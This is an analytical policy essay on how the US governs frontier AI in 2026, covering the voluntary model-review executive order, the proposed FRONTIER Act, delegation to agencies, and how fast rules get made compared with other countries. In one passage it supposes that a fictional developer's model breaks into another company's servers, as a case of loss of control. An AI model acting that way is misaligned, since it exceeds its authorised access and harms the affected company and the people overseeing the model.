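Hamilton would have been disappointed by how the administration divided responsibility. The order gave the lead to three agencies and a consulting role to several others, which Daniel Remler of CNAS called a "three-headed hydra" in the same commentary on the White House text. According to 高, the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were running the work together in early August, with no single official in charge. A company unhappy with a decision could not easily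 tell which of them to hold responsible.

Trump tried to fix this on 4 October by naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal AI policy. The task force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The president had set up a review process for frontier models four months before he asked his advisers what that role should be. Wu might call this a sensible way to learn about a new industry, though Cortez would probably want to know what happens after the report.

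### The order on "super intelligence"

The task force takes its name from Executive Order 14434, the renaming order of 29 September, which adds nothing to the testing framework. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text, which gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. An ordinary program that forecasts demand for an agency's services could therefore count as super intelligence. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

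Trump had proposed the name in a speech to the United Nations a week earlier. He thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times described the change as an attempt to improve AI's reputation, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. A week is very quick for a government-wide change, but Trump could move this fast partly because the change required very little of anyone.

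Trump's science adviser had to draft a statutory definition by 28 November, and that definition could have more effect than the new name. If it were based on the order's description of systems that do "much more than imitate" human intelligence, it might cover fewer technologies than the current one. Some older laws could then stop applying to simpler systems if Congress adopted it.

### Why the administration prefers cooperation

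The administration believes that American companies lead the world in AI because the government has mostly left them alone. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration works "hand-in-hand" with industry, and contrasts this with the "top-down" regulation it attributes to President Biden. On the day of the September order, the vice president repeated the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Officials also fear losing to China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by STL.News.

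David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, defended the order on similar grounds. He argued that a company could complete a 30-day review alongside its other preparations for a release, whereas a 90-day review would have delayed the release. He also expected the framework to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every minor update, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). These are good reasons to keep a review short and narrow, but they don't explain why companies should be free to refuse one, since Congress could pass a mandatory review that was equally short and narrow.

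Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objects to compulsory rules as such. He told a cybersecurity conference in August that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted, according to The Straits Times. This is an exaggeration, since officials had just spent two months writing a voluntary framework that they evidently expected to last longer. He is more convincing in calling for a flexible structure that would encourage companies and the government to share what they know. A developer that trusts officials may tell them about a danger they had never thought to ask about. If the same disclosure could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to review it first, and they might advise saying as little as possible.

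The administration can also defend some of its secrecy. Hamilton counted secrecy among the executive's advantages, and a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers learn which skills matter, or help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. But James Sanders, another CNAS researcher, called the classification unusual in his comments on the White House text. Although evaluators often keep benchmark questions secret, they routinely publish their methods and results, even for cyber risks. Sanders accepted, though, that a classified process gives officials more freedom to choose which models to cover.

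### A review that companies can decline

The main criticism of the framework is that it binds only those who join. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, argued in the same commentary on the White House text that companies building the equivalent of cyber weapons can choose whether to involve the government, which leaves national security dependent on the "judgment and goodwill" of a few firms. He thought the arrangement could work for a time, but not indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service identified the same gap and added that the framework could miss risks if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short.

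Some dangers would go unexamined even if developers cooperated. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. The process also applies only to models that a company plans to release to others. James Sanders worried that this could encourage developers to keep more of their best models for internal use, possibly for research on the next generation. The three state laws, by contrast, require large developers to report to officials on catastrophic risks from internal use.

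Other critics complain instead that companies can't really refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the programme amounts to "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically decline once the White House considers its model a security risk, as 高 reported. Other companies have reason to be careful after Anthropic's experience. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. Londoño, the Cato analyst, warned that a government role in deciding who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

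Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different companies. An American developer that wants federal contracts, export approvals and no conflict with the White House will find the framework hard to refuse. A foreign developer, or a small one that has never dealt with Washington, might ignore it without much consequence. The programme probably puts the most pressure on the companies that were already cooperating.

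Officials may prefer informal pressure because they can adjust it to each case, but it frustrates developers. Before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about inconsistent safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models, and called for open rules made with Congress. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI was already asking for mandatory testing before release, according to The Decoder.

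Cortez's objection also applies to Executive Order 14409. The order has no expiry date and sets no deadline for officials to replace the voluntary framework with a binding rule or decide that they don't need one. The framework could therefore stay in place for years because nobody revises it, as happened with the FDA's software policy.

The agencies' work under the order would still be useful if Congress later wanted something stronger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect when a model has become dangerous, and that the order has agencies building one. Congress could require developers to have their models tested against that benchmark and leave the agencies to keep it up to date. The order's clause against licensing would not prevent this, since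 a president's order cannot limit what Congress enacts.

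## The case for a statute that leaves the details to an agency

Congress could require developers to test their models against a government benchmark and leave officials to keep the benchmark current. It already delegates in this way on many technical subjects. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common pollutants to levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Congress left the permitted amount of soot to the agency, which since 1977 has had to review the science every five years.

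Supporters of this approach hope to combine the binding force of a statute with the flexibility of an executive instrument. But legislators have to trust the officials who write the rules, so most of the argument is about how much power to hand over and to whom.

### Why legislators delegate

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Legislators can write detailed policy themselves, which takes time and knowledge they may not have, or they can give the job to an agency, which knows more but may want something different.

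A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. The outcome of a policy is x = p + ω, where p is the policy and ω is a fact about the world that the agency knows and the legislature doesn't. ω has mean zero and variance σ². The legislature wants x to equal 0, and its loss is x². If it fixes the policy itself, its best choice is p = 0, and its expected loss is σ². If it delegates, the agency observes ω and sets p so that x equals its own preferred outcome, a. The legislature then loses a², so it should delegate whenever a² is smaller than σ².

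Suppose σ² is 9. If the agency's preference is 2 units from the legislature's, the legislature's loss from delegating is only 4, so delegating is better. If a new president appoints someone 4 units away, the loss rises to 16, and the legislature would do better to write the details itself, even though it will get some of them wrong.

Frontier AI is unusually uncertain, which makes σ² large and favours delegation. However, the model assumes that the agency knows ω. If Commerce Department officials understand AI little better than Congress does, Congress gives up control for little benefit.

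Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They scored each law by the share of its provisions that gave power to the executive, and lowered the score for procedural limits on that power. Under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress, legislators gave the executive less discretion and were more inclined to choose independent agencies over cabinet departments. These tendencies across many laws can't predict the fate of one AI bill, but they suggest that the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will hesitate to give President Trump's commerce secretary broad powers, however uncertain the technology is.

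### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The leading example of delegation in American AI policy began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. According to a summary by Trahan's office, the draft would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a statutory basis and a director chosen by the commerce secretary. The secretary could also have made rules setting minimum quality standards, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

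Critics mostly attacked its three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calling preemption a "generational mistake". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought preemption would make it do more harm than good.

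The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts that concerned the Commerce Department, then introduced those parts on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements compiled by Lori Trahan's office. The office chose favourable comments, though several also asked for changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) did too. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

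### Who the bill covers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report by release; incident reports within 72 hours |
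| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Registration; published safety framework; annual compliance audit; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

To decide which developers are large, the states look only at revenue, whereas the federal bill requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test to enter a higher tier. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, expects the spending test to spare smaller innovators, according to Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On its own, the spending test would also reach a young company that has raised billions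 of dollars but sold little. Because both tests are required, however, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, even if it used a very dangerous model internally.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage, but adds help with cyber weapons to the list of causes. Its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. If a model from Pinecrest, the fictional developer, broke into another company's servers, Pinecrest would find it harder to justify not reporting the incident than under the state laws. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so Pinecrest's lawyers could still argue that the break-in didn't count.

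The maximum fine for hiding such an incident is $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation. If Pinecrest hid the incident for 30 days after the deadline, it could owe $30 million, or 1.5% of its $2 billion annual revenue.

### What the agency would decide

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to complete three sets of rules. That is a short time for rules that must go through public comment.

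One set of rules would fix minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have to review it every year. The state laws largely let each company decide what its framework requires. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could presumably require every framework to include tests for a particular hacking skill, then add another skill the next year. The other rules would govern the licensing of verifiers and define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. Because developers update their models constantly, that definition could determine how often they have to publish a new report.

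The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow". It is narrowest for the thresholds on computation, revenue and spending, which the Under Secretary may raise but not lower. This protects small companies from an official who wants to extend the rules to them. However, the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computation threshold because they let developers build an equally capable model with less computation.

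If a dangerous model could be trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations in 2029, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law. Congress would have to amend the statute, which delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### Verifiers who judge whether safeguards are good enough

Under the bill, as in Illinois, an annual audit mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate.

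An organisation that wants a licence as a verifier must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. Once hired, it must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

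The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would probably bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass easily, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would nonetheless refuse to accept a 1% risk of a disaster that size. The bill doesn't specify how to value deaths or whether a company's profits count as benefits. The Under Secretary could settle these questions by rule. Otherwise each verifier would settle them for itself, and Congress would have delegated its most important safety judgement to a private organisation.

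Supporters think private verifiers can adapt faster than legislators or officials. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favours a market of independent verifiers, told Trahan's office that AI moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and freeze them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence when new technology makes its methods obsolete, which gives verifiers a reason to keep up. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, thinks legislators should first define what an audit would measure. Under the bill, companies would learn what an audit would measure only after the Under Secretary had written the rules and approved the verifiers' plans.

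A verifier's recommendations have limited force because the Under Secretary decides when corrective action is compulsory, and the bill does not directly fine a developer for rejecting a recommendation. The requirement to hire a verifier also starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier that has room for clients. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the first licence followed on 1 December, the very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire a verifier.

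### The power to suspend a model

The commerce secretary, not the Under Secretary, could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users or purposes.

Suppose the secretary serves Pinecrest with a provisional order on day 0. The secretary must normally warn the company first and let it fix the problem, but may skip this step if the danger is too imminent. Pinecrest has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses by day 45. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

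Until the order became final, Pinecrest could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The company could therefore lose six weeks of sales because of a mistaken order. If it ignored the order, it could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. The text therefore lets a secretary argue that a risk is present today even if the harm might be years away, though a court would probably want more than that.

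The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised measures like the June letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. But officials who gave a different reason for restricting a model, such as keeping technology from foreigners, could say that the limit did not apply to them.

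### Room for stricter state laws

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The restriction is much narrower than the ban in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The ban on those laws would start as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have another year to publish a framework. State whistleblower protections would presumably survive, since the ban doesn't list them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft contained federal whistleblower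 protections, but the July bill has none.

On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the ban with a federal minimum standard. State laws more protective than the federal one would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which reported that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Epstein and O'Halloran would expect a party to put more of its demands into the statute when the other party runs the executive. A simpler explanation is that Trahan needed Republican votes in the House less after the election.

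It may be hard to tell which state laws meet the federal floor, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide. For a company's second violation, New York can impose up to $3 million, while the July federal bill allows $1 million a day. New York's penalty is therefore stricter for a violation that lasts two days but weaker for one that lasts a week. A floor would work better if Congress said whether to compare entire laws or individual provisions, and assigned someone to compare them.

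### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, lets the government set the computation threshold above which AI developers have safety duties, a decision the FRONTIER Act mostly keeps in Congress. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to accidents. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation, the same figure as in the American laws, and the government can raise or lower it without a vote in the National Assembly.

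Article 75 of the constitution allows such decrees only on matters that a statute has specifically delegated, or to carry out a statute, so the president can't use this power to create unrelated duties.

The politics don't fit Epstein and O'Halloran's theory well. The Assembly passed the act in December 2024, when the opposition held the majority and President Yoon Suk Yeol was suspended after his impeachment. It probably delegated anyway because South Korean statutes routinely leave figures like this to a decree, whoever is in office.

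However, an adjustable threshold doesn't make the law strong. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If that proves too little to influence a frontier developer, officials can't raise the maximum by decree.

### Licensing models without public comment

The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers but not models. A stricter delegation would require a developer to get permission for each model. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the National Security Agency examine models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the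 agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a system that could require approval before a company trains a model, publishes its weights or gives customers online access. They base it on aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts would not let an agency derive this power from an existing one. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, so they propose that Congress exempt model licensing from notice and comment, the usual public consultation on agency rules.

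The exemption would matter mainly for the standards that every applicant has to meet. It would make little difference to a decision on a single model, because the Administrative Procedure Act treats granting or refusing one company's licence as an order, not a rule, and orders don't need public comment. Suppose a new model turned out to be good at designing viruses in a way that nobody had thought to test for. The exemption would let the agency add a test to the standards that week. Otherwise, the agency might have to delay other licences while it collected comments, or grant them under a standard that it knew was inadequate. It could try to skip the comments by claiming good cause, but a developer could then challenge that claim in court.

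Public comments are useful, though. Outside researchers can point out that a test doesn't work, and small developers can explain that they can't afford it. The agency also has to give reasons for rejecting their objections, which helps a court decide whether it acted sensibly. Large developers would still talk to officials about their own licences, so an exemption from public comment would mostly exclude everyone else.

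Congress could let an agency gain much of the speed of skipping public comment while still requiring it. An urgent standard could take effect at once but expire after 180 days unless the agency had taken comments and reissued it. This resembles the temporary rules that Nathan Cortez recommended for new technologies. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious and puts all its regulations through the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which includes the good-cause exception.

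### Too much power for one official

The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require the Senate to confirm the choice. The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the confidential reports, and the secretary alone would decide whether to suspend a model. A secretary who disliked a company, or wanted to help its competitor, could do a lot of damage in 45 days.

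The bill does limit this power. The secretary must tell Congress about an emergency order within three days and publish any final order. The Justice Department, not the Commerce Department, sues for fines, and state attorneys general who join the system can sue too. These limits seem adequate for ordinary enforcement, but provisional orders are more worrying. Congress could reduce the danger by letting a court review a provisional order within a few days.

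An official could also do too little. The verification requirement never starts if the Under Secretary never licenses a verifier, and Trump's administration has said it prefers cooperation to regulation. Congress could set a fixed start date and allow any auditor that meets the bill's independence tests to do the verification until licensed verifiers exist. Senate confirmation would also help, since senators could ask a nominee about the deadlines. An independent commission would be further from the president's control, but courts have recently made that independence less secure.

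### Capture by the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to this because a few companies have a great deal of money at stake, and officials who understand the models can often earn far more working for those companies.

The verifiers would have a more direct conflict of interest, because each very large developer would choose and pay its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent the same conflict in AI audits.

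The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and report directly to the government, not through the developer. They could lose their licence if a model they approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations held one.

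It would be safer for the Under Secretary to assign a verifier to each company and pay for the work from fees on all the companies. Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but left the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and decide. The commission studied it but never set up the system. If legislators want independent verifiers, they should probably put the method of choosing them in the statute.

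Companies would still influence the details if Congress or the White House wrote them, since companies also lobby legislators and meet White House officials in private. In an ordinary rulemaking, the agency normally posts the companies' written comments on a public docket, where their critics can read and answer them.

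## How fast each instrument can be made

The dates below show separately how long each measure took to adopt and how much longer it was before developers had to do anything. The second period can be longer than the first. These dates give a better idea of the problem than Sean Cairncross's claim that AI rules would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Time is measured from the date officials or legislators first made a proposal public. "Adopted" means signed or, in China, published. Only duties on developers count, since an order can assign work to officials without affecting any company.

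| Instrument | First proposed | Adopted | First duty on developers | First enforcement power | Months to adopt | Further months to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 21 July 2023 | 30 October 2023 | Late January 2024 | Late January 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Spring 2026 | 2 June 2026 | None | None | About 2 | – |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 38 | 14 |
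| SB 53 (California) | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 9 | 3 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 9 | 12 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | At most 18 | 5 to 6 |
| FRONTIER Act | 4 June 2026 | Not adopted | – | – | 6 so far | – |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 3 | 1 |

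Two of the table's starting dates are rough. For Executive Order 14409, the table counts from Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026, because the White House drafted the order in private. For SB 315, it counts from January 2025, when the legislative session opened. Illinois legislators often put new text into an old bill, so the actual time could be much shorter.

The executive instruments took about three months or less to adopt, and the California and New York laws took about nine months. This gap is smaller than the usual contrast between quick presidents and slow legislatures suggests. The EU took more than three years.

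The starting date can change these figures a lot. California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 but added the duties on safety frameworks only in July, so the most important part of the law passed in under three months. Counted from February 2024, when Wiener introduced the vetoed SB 1047, the law took almost 20 months. Similarly, the European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The member governments added some to their joint position in December 2022, and the EU adopted the final act 18 months later.

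### Waiting for a law to take effect

Legislators choose how long companies have to prepare. California allowed three months, which was probably enough because SB 53 mostly requires documents that the large developers already published. New York allowed a year and has to set up a new office in that time. Illinois put off its audits until January 2028, about 17 months after the governor signed the law. Few organisations know how to audit a frontier developer, so some delay was hard to avoid.

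Developers of new general-purpose AI models had to comply with the EU's rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules with fines for another year.

The FRONTIER Act would also take effect slowly. If Congress passed the July text on 1 March 2027, large developers would not have to publish a safety framework until March 2028, 21 months after the first draft appeared. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

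### From months to model progress

A delay of nine months matters more if models improve quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter 80% success rate, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June. The conversions here from months to doublings use four months.

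If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) during the t months it takes to make a measure. A law that takes two years therefore spans six doublings. If the fictional developer Pinecrest had a model that could do one-hour tasks when drafting began, its model two years later could do 64-hour tasks.

China's measures took one doubling to go from first proposal to first duty, Biden's order about one and a half, SB 53 three and the RAISE Act five and a half. The EU's rules took 13, and almost 16 by the time the Commission could enforce them. These figures apply the current pace to every measure for comparison. Models improved more slowly in 2021 and 2022, so fewer than 13 doublings actually occurred between the EU's first proposal and its first duty.

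The result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. At METR's estimate of 89 days, the horizon would grow nearly 300-fold in two years. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would grow only 11-fold. METR also warned in May that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so it is unclear whether the newest models have followed the trend. The tasks are mostly in software, and a longer horizon there doesn't translate directly into more danger.

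The horizon would grow by about 1% in Cairncross's 48 hours. Even at the fastest of these rates, only an extremely fragile regime could become obsolete in that time.

### How long agencies take to write rules

When a statute leaves the details to an agency, the agency must write rules after the legislature has passed the law, which takes more time. Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies can no longer issue important rules in a reasonable time.

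Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, used Interior Department records to check the belief that rulemaking had ossified, or slowed down. They collected the 2,718 rules that the department put through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990, and compared those from before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification had supposedly set in. The average time from proposal to final rule had changed little. Most rules took less than a year, and the vast majority took less than two. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was "mixed at best".

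The law professor Richard Pierce objected in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the study began timing rules too late, because an agency may spend years preparing a proposal that can survive a lawsuit. He cited research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half afterwards. The EPA also often kept changing its rules for years after issuing them.

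Pierce's other main objection was that most rules are uncontroversial, and nobody had claimed that those were slow to make. He thought ossification affected high-stakes rules, the hundred or so each year that the White House classes as economically significant. He admitted that nobody had studied a large sample of these.

Pierce went too far when he used the EPA's ratio to estimate that most of the Interior Department's rules had actually taken six to eight years. If routine rules are easy, as he says, the department probably didn't spend years preparing each one. But his two objections are strong for AI. A rule that told a handful of very rich companies how to test their models would be highly contested, and the agency would expect the companies to sue.

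Other research mostly supports the Yackees, without settling the question for contested rules. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data from every active federal rulemaking agency between 1983 and 2006 and found that agencies could issue rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) notes that the study covered all non-routine rules, which partly answers Pierce's complaint about trivial ones. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. State agencies may also be able to make rules despite procedural constraints, which matters because New York's new AI office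 can write rules. Yackee and Yackee's *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders, and their answers suggested that their agencies issue many rules.

The two sides' figures differ widely when converted into model progress. An Interior Department rule that took the median time would go from proposal to final text in fewer than three doublings. A rule that took the EPA's average of five and a half years would need more than 16. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would allow one and a half.

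A deadline in the statute should help agencies finish rules sooner. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress had also set a deadline. An AI statute passed in 2027 could include a deadline but would come from a divided government.

The only attempt so far at a federal reporting rule for frontier models fits Pierce's account better. Biden's order let the Commerce Department demand information from developers within 90 days, but the department wanted quarterly reports and chose to require them by rule. It proposed the rule in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

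Pierce blames the courts for most of the delay and gives an example from before they supervised agencies closely. In 1852 Congress created a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions but follow no other procedure, and courts could not review its decisions. Pierce praises it for taking all the necessary steps within five years. Five years would be 15 doublings for AI, so removing judicial review would not by itself make an agency fast enough.

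### Why China moved so quickly

China's interim measures were made faster than any other binding rules in the table. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May, and published the final text on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data, label certain generated content, act against illegal content and respect "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

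Chinese regulators could do this with existing powers. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and two data laws from 2021 already let them inspect and punish companies. They could also build on earlier AI rules. Rules on recommendation algorithms had created the algorithm registry in 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other generated media, had taken effect in January 2023. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how Chinese officials reuse tools and expertise from one set of rules in the next.

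They also removed several of the draft's hardest demands. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version only required them to take effective measures to improve the data. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced prohibited content, and exempted research and internal use. Arguing with companies over the original demands might have taken much longer.

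China's 2023 generative AI measures took effect quickly partly because they needed no legislative vote and faced no serious threat of lawsuits. But the deep synthesis rules came from the same regulator, under the same political system, and took almost a year from draft to effect, so something else must also have helped in 2023. Chinese companies wanted to release their own chatbots that year and needed to know what the government would allow, which gave them less reason to delay the rules than if they had already been free to sell. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect.

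Statutes are not especially quick to make in China. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the legislature that year, but did not submit one.

### Did the June order move quickly because it asked for little?

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) pointed out that Executive Order 14409 set a fast timetable and imposed no formal requirements on developers. Its 30- and 60-day deadlines all apply to federal agencies, so the White House didn't have to find a statute that would support new duties on companies or write a rule that could survive a lawsuit.

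The order's drafting history also suggests that stronger demands slowed it down, since companies have less reason to fight an order they can ignore. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration argued for months and changed its mind several times, Mondaq reports. Trump then called off the May signing, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

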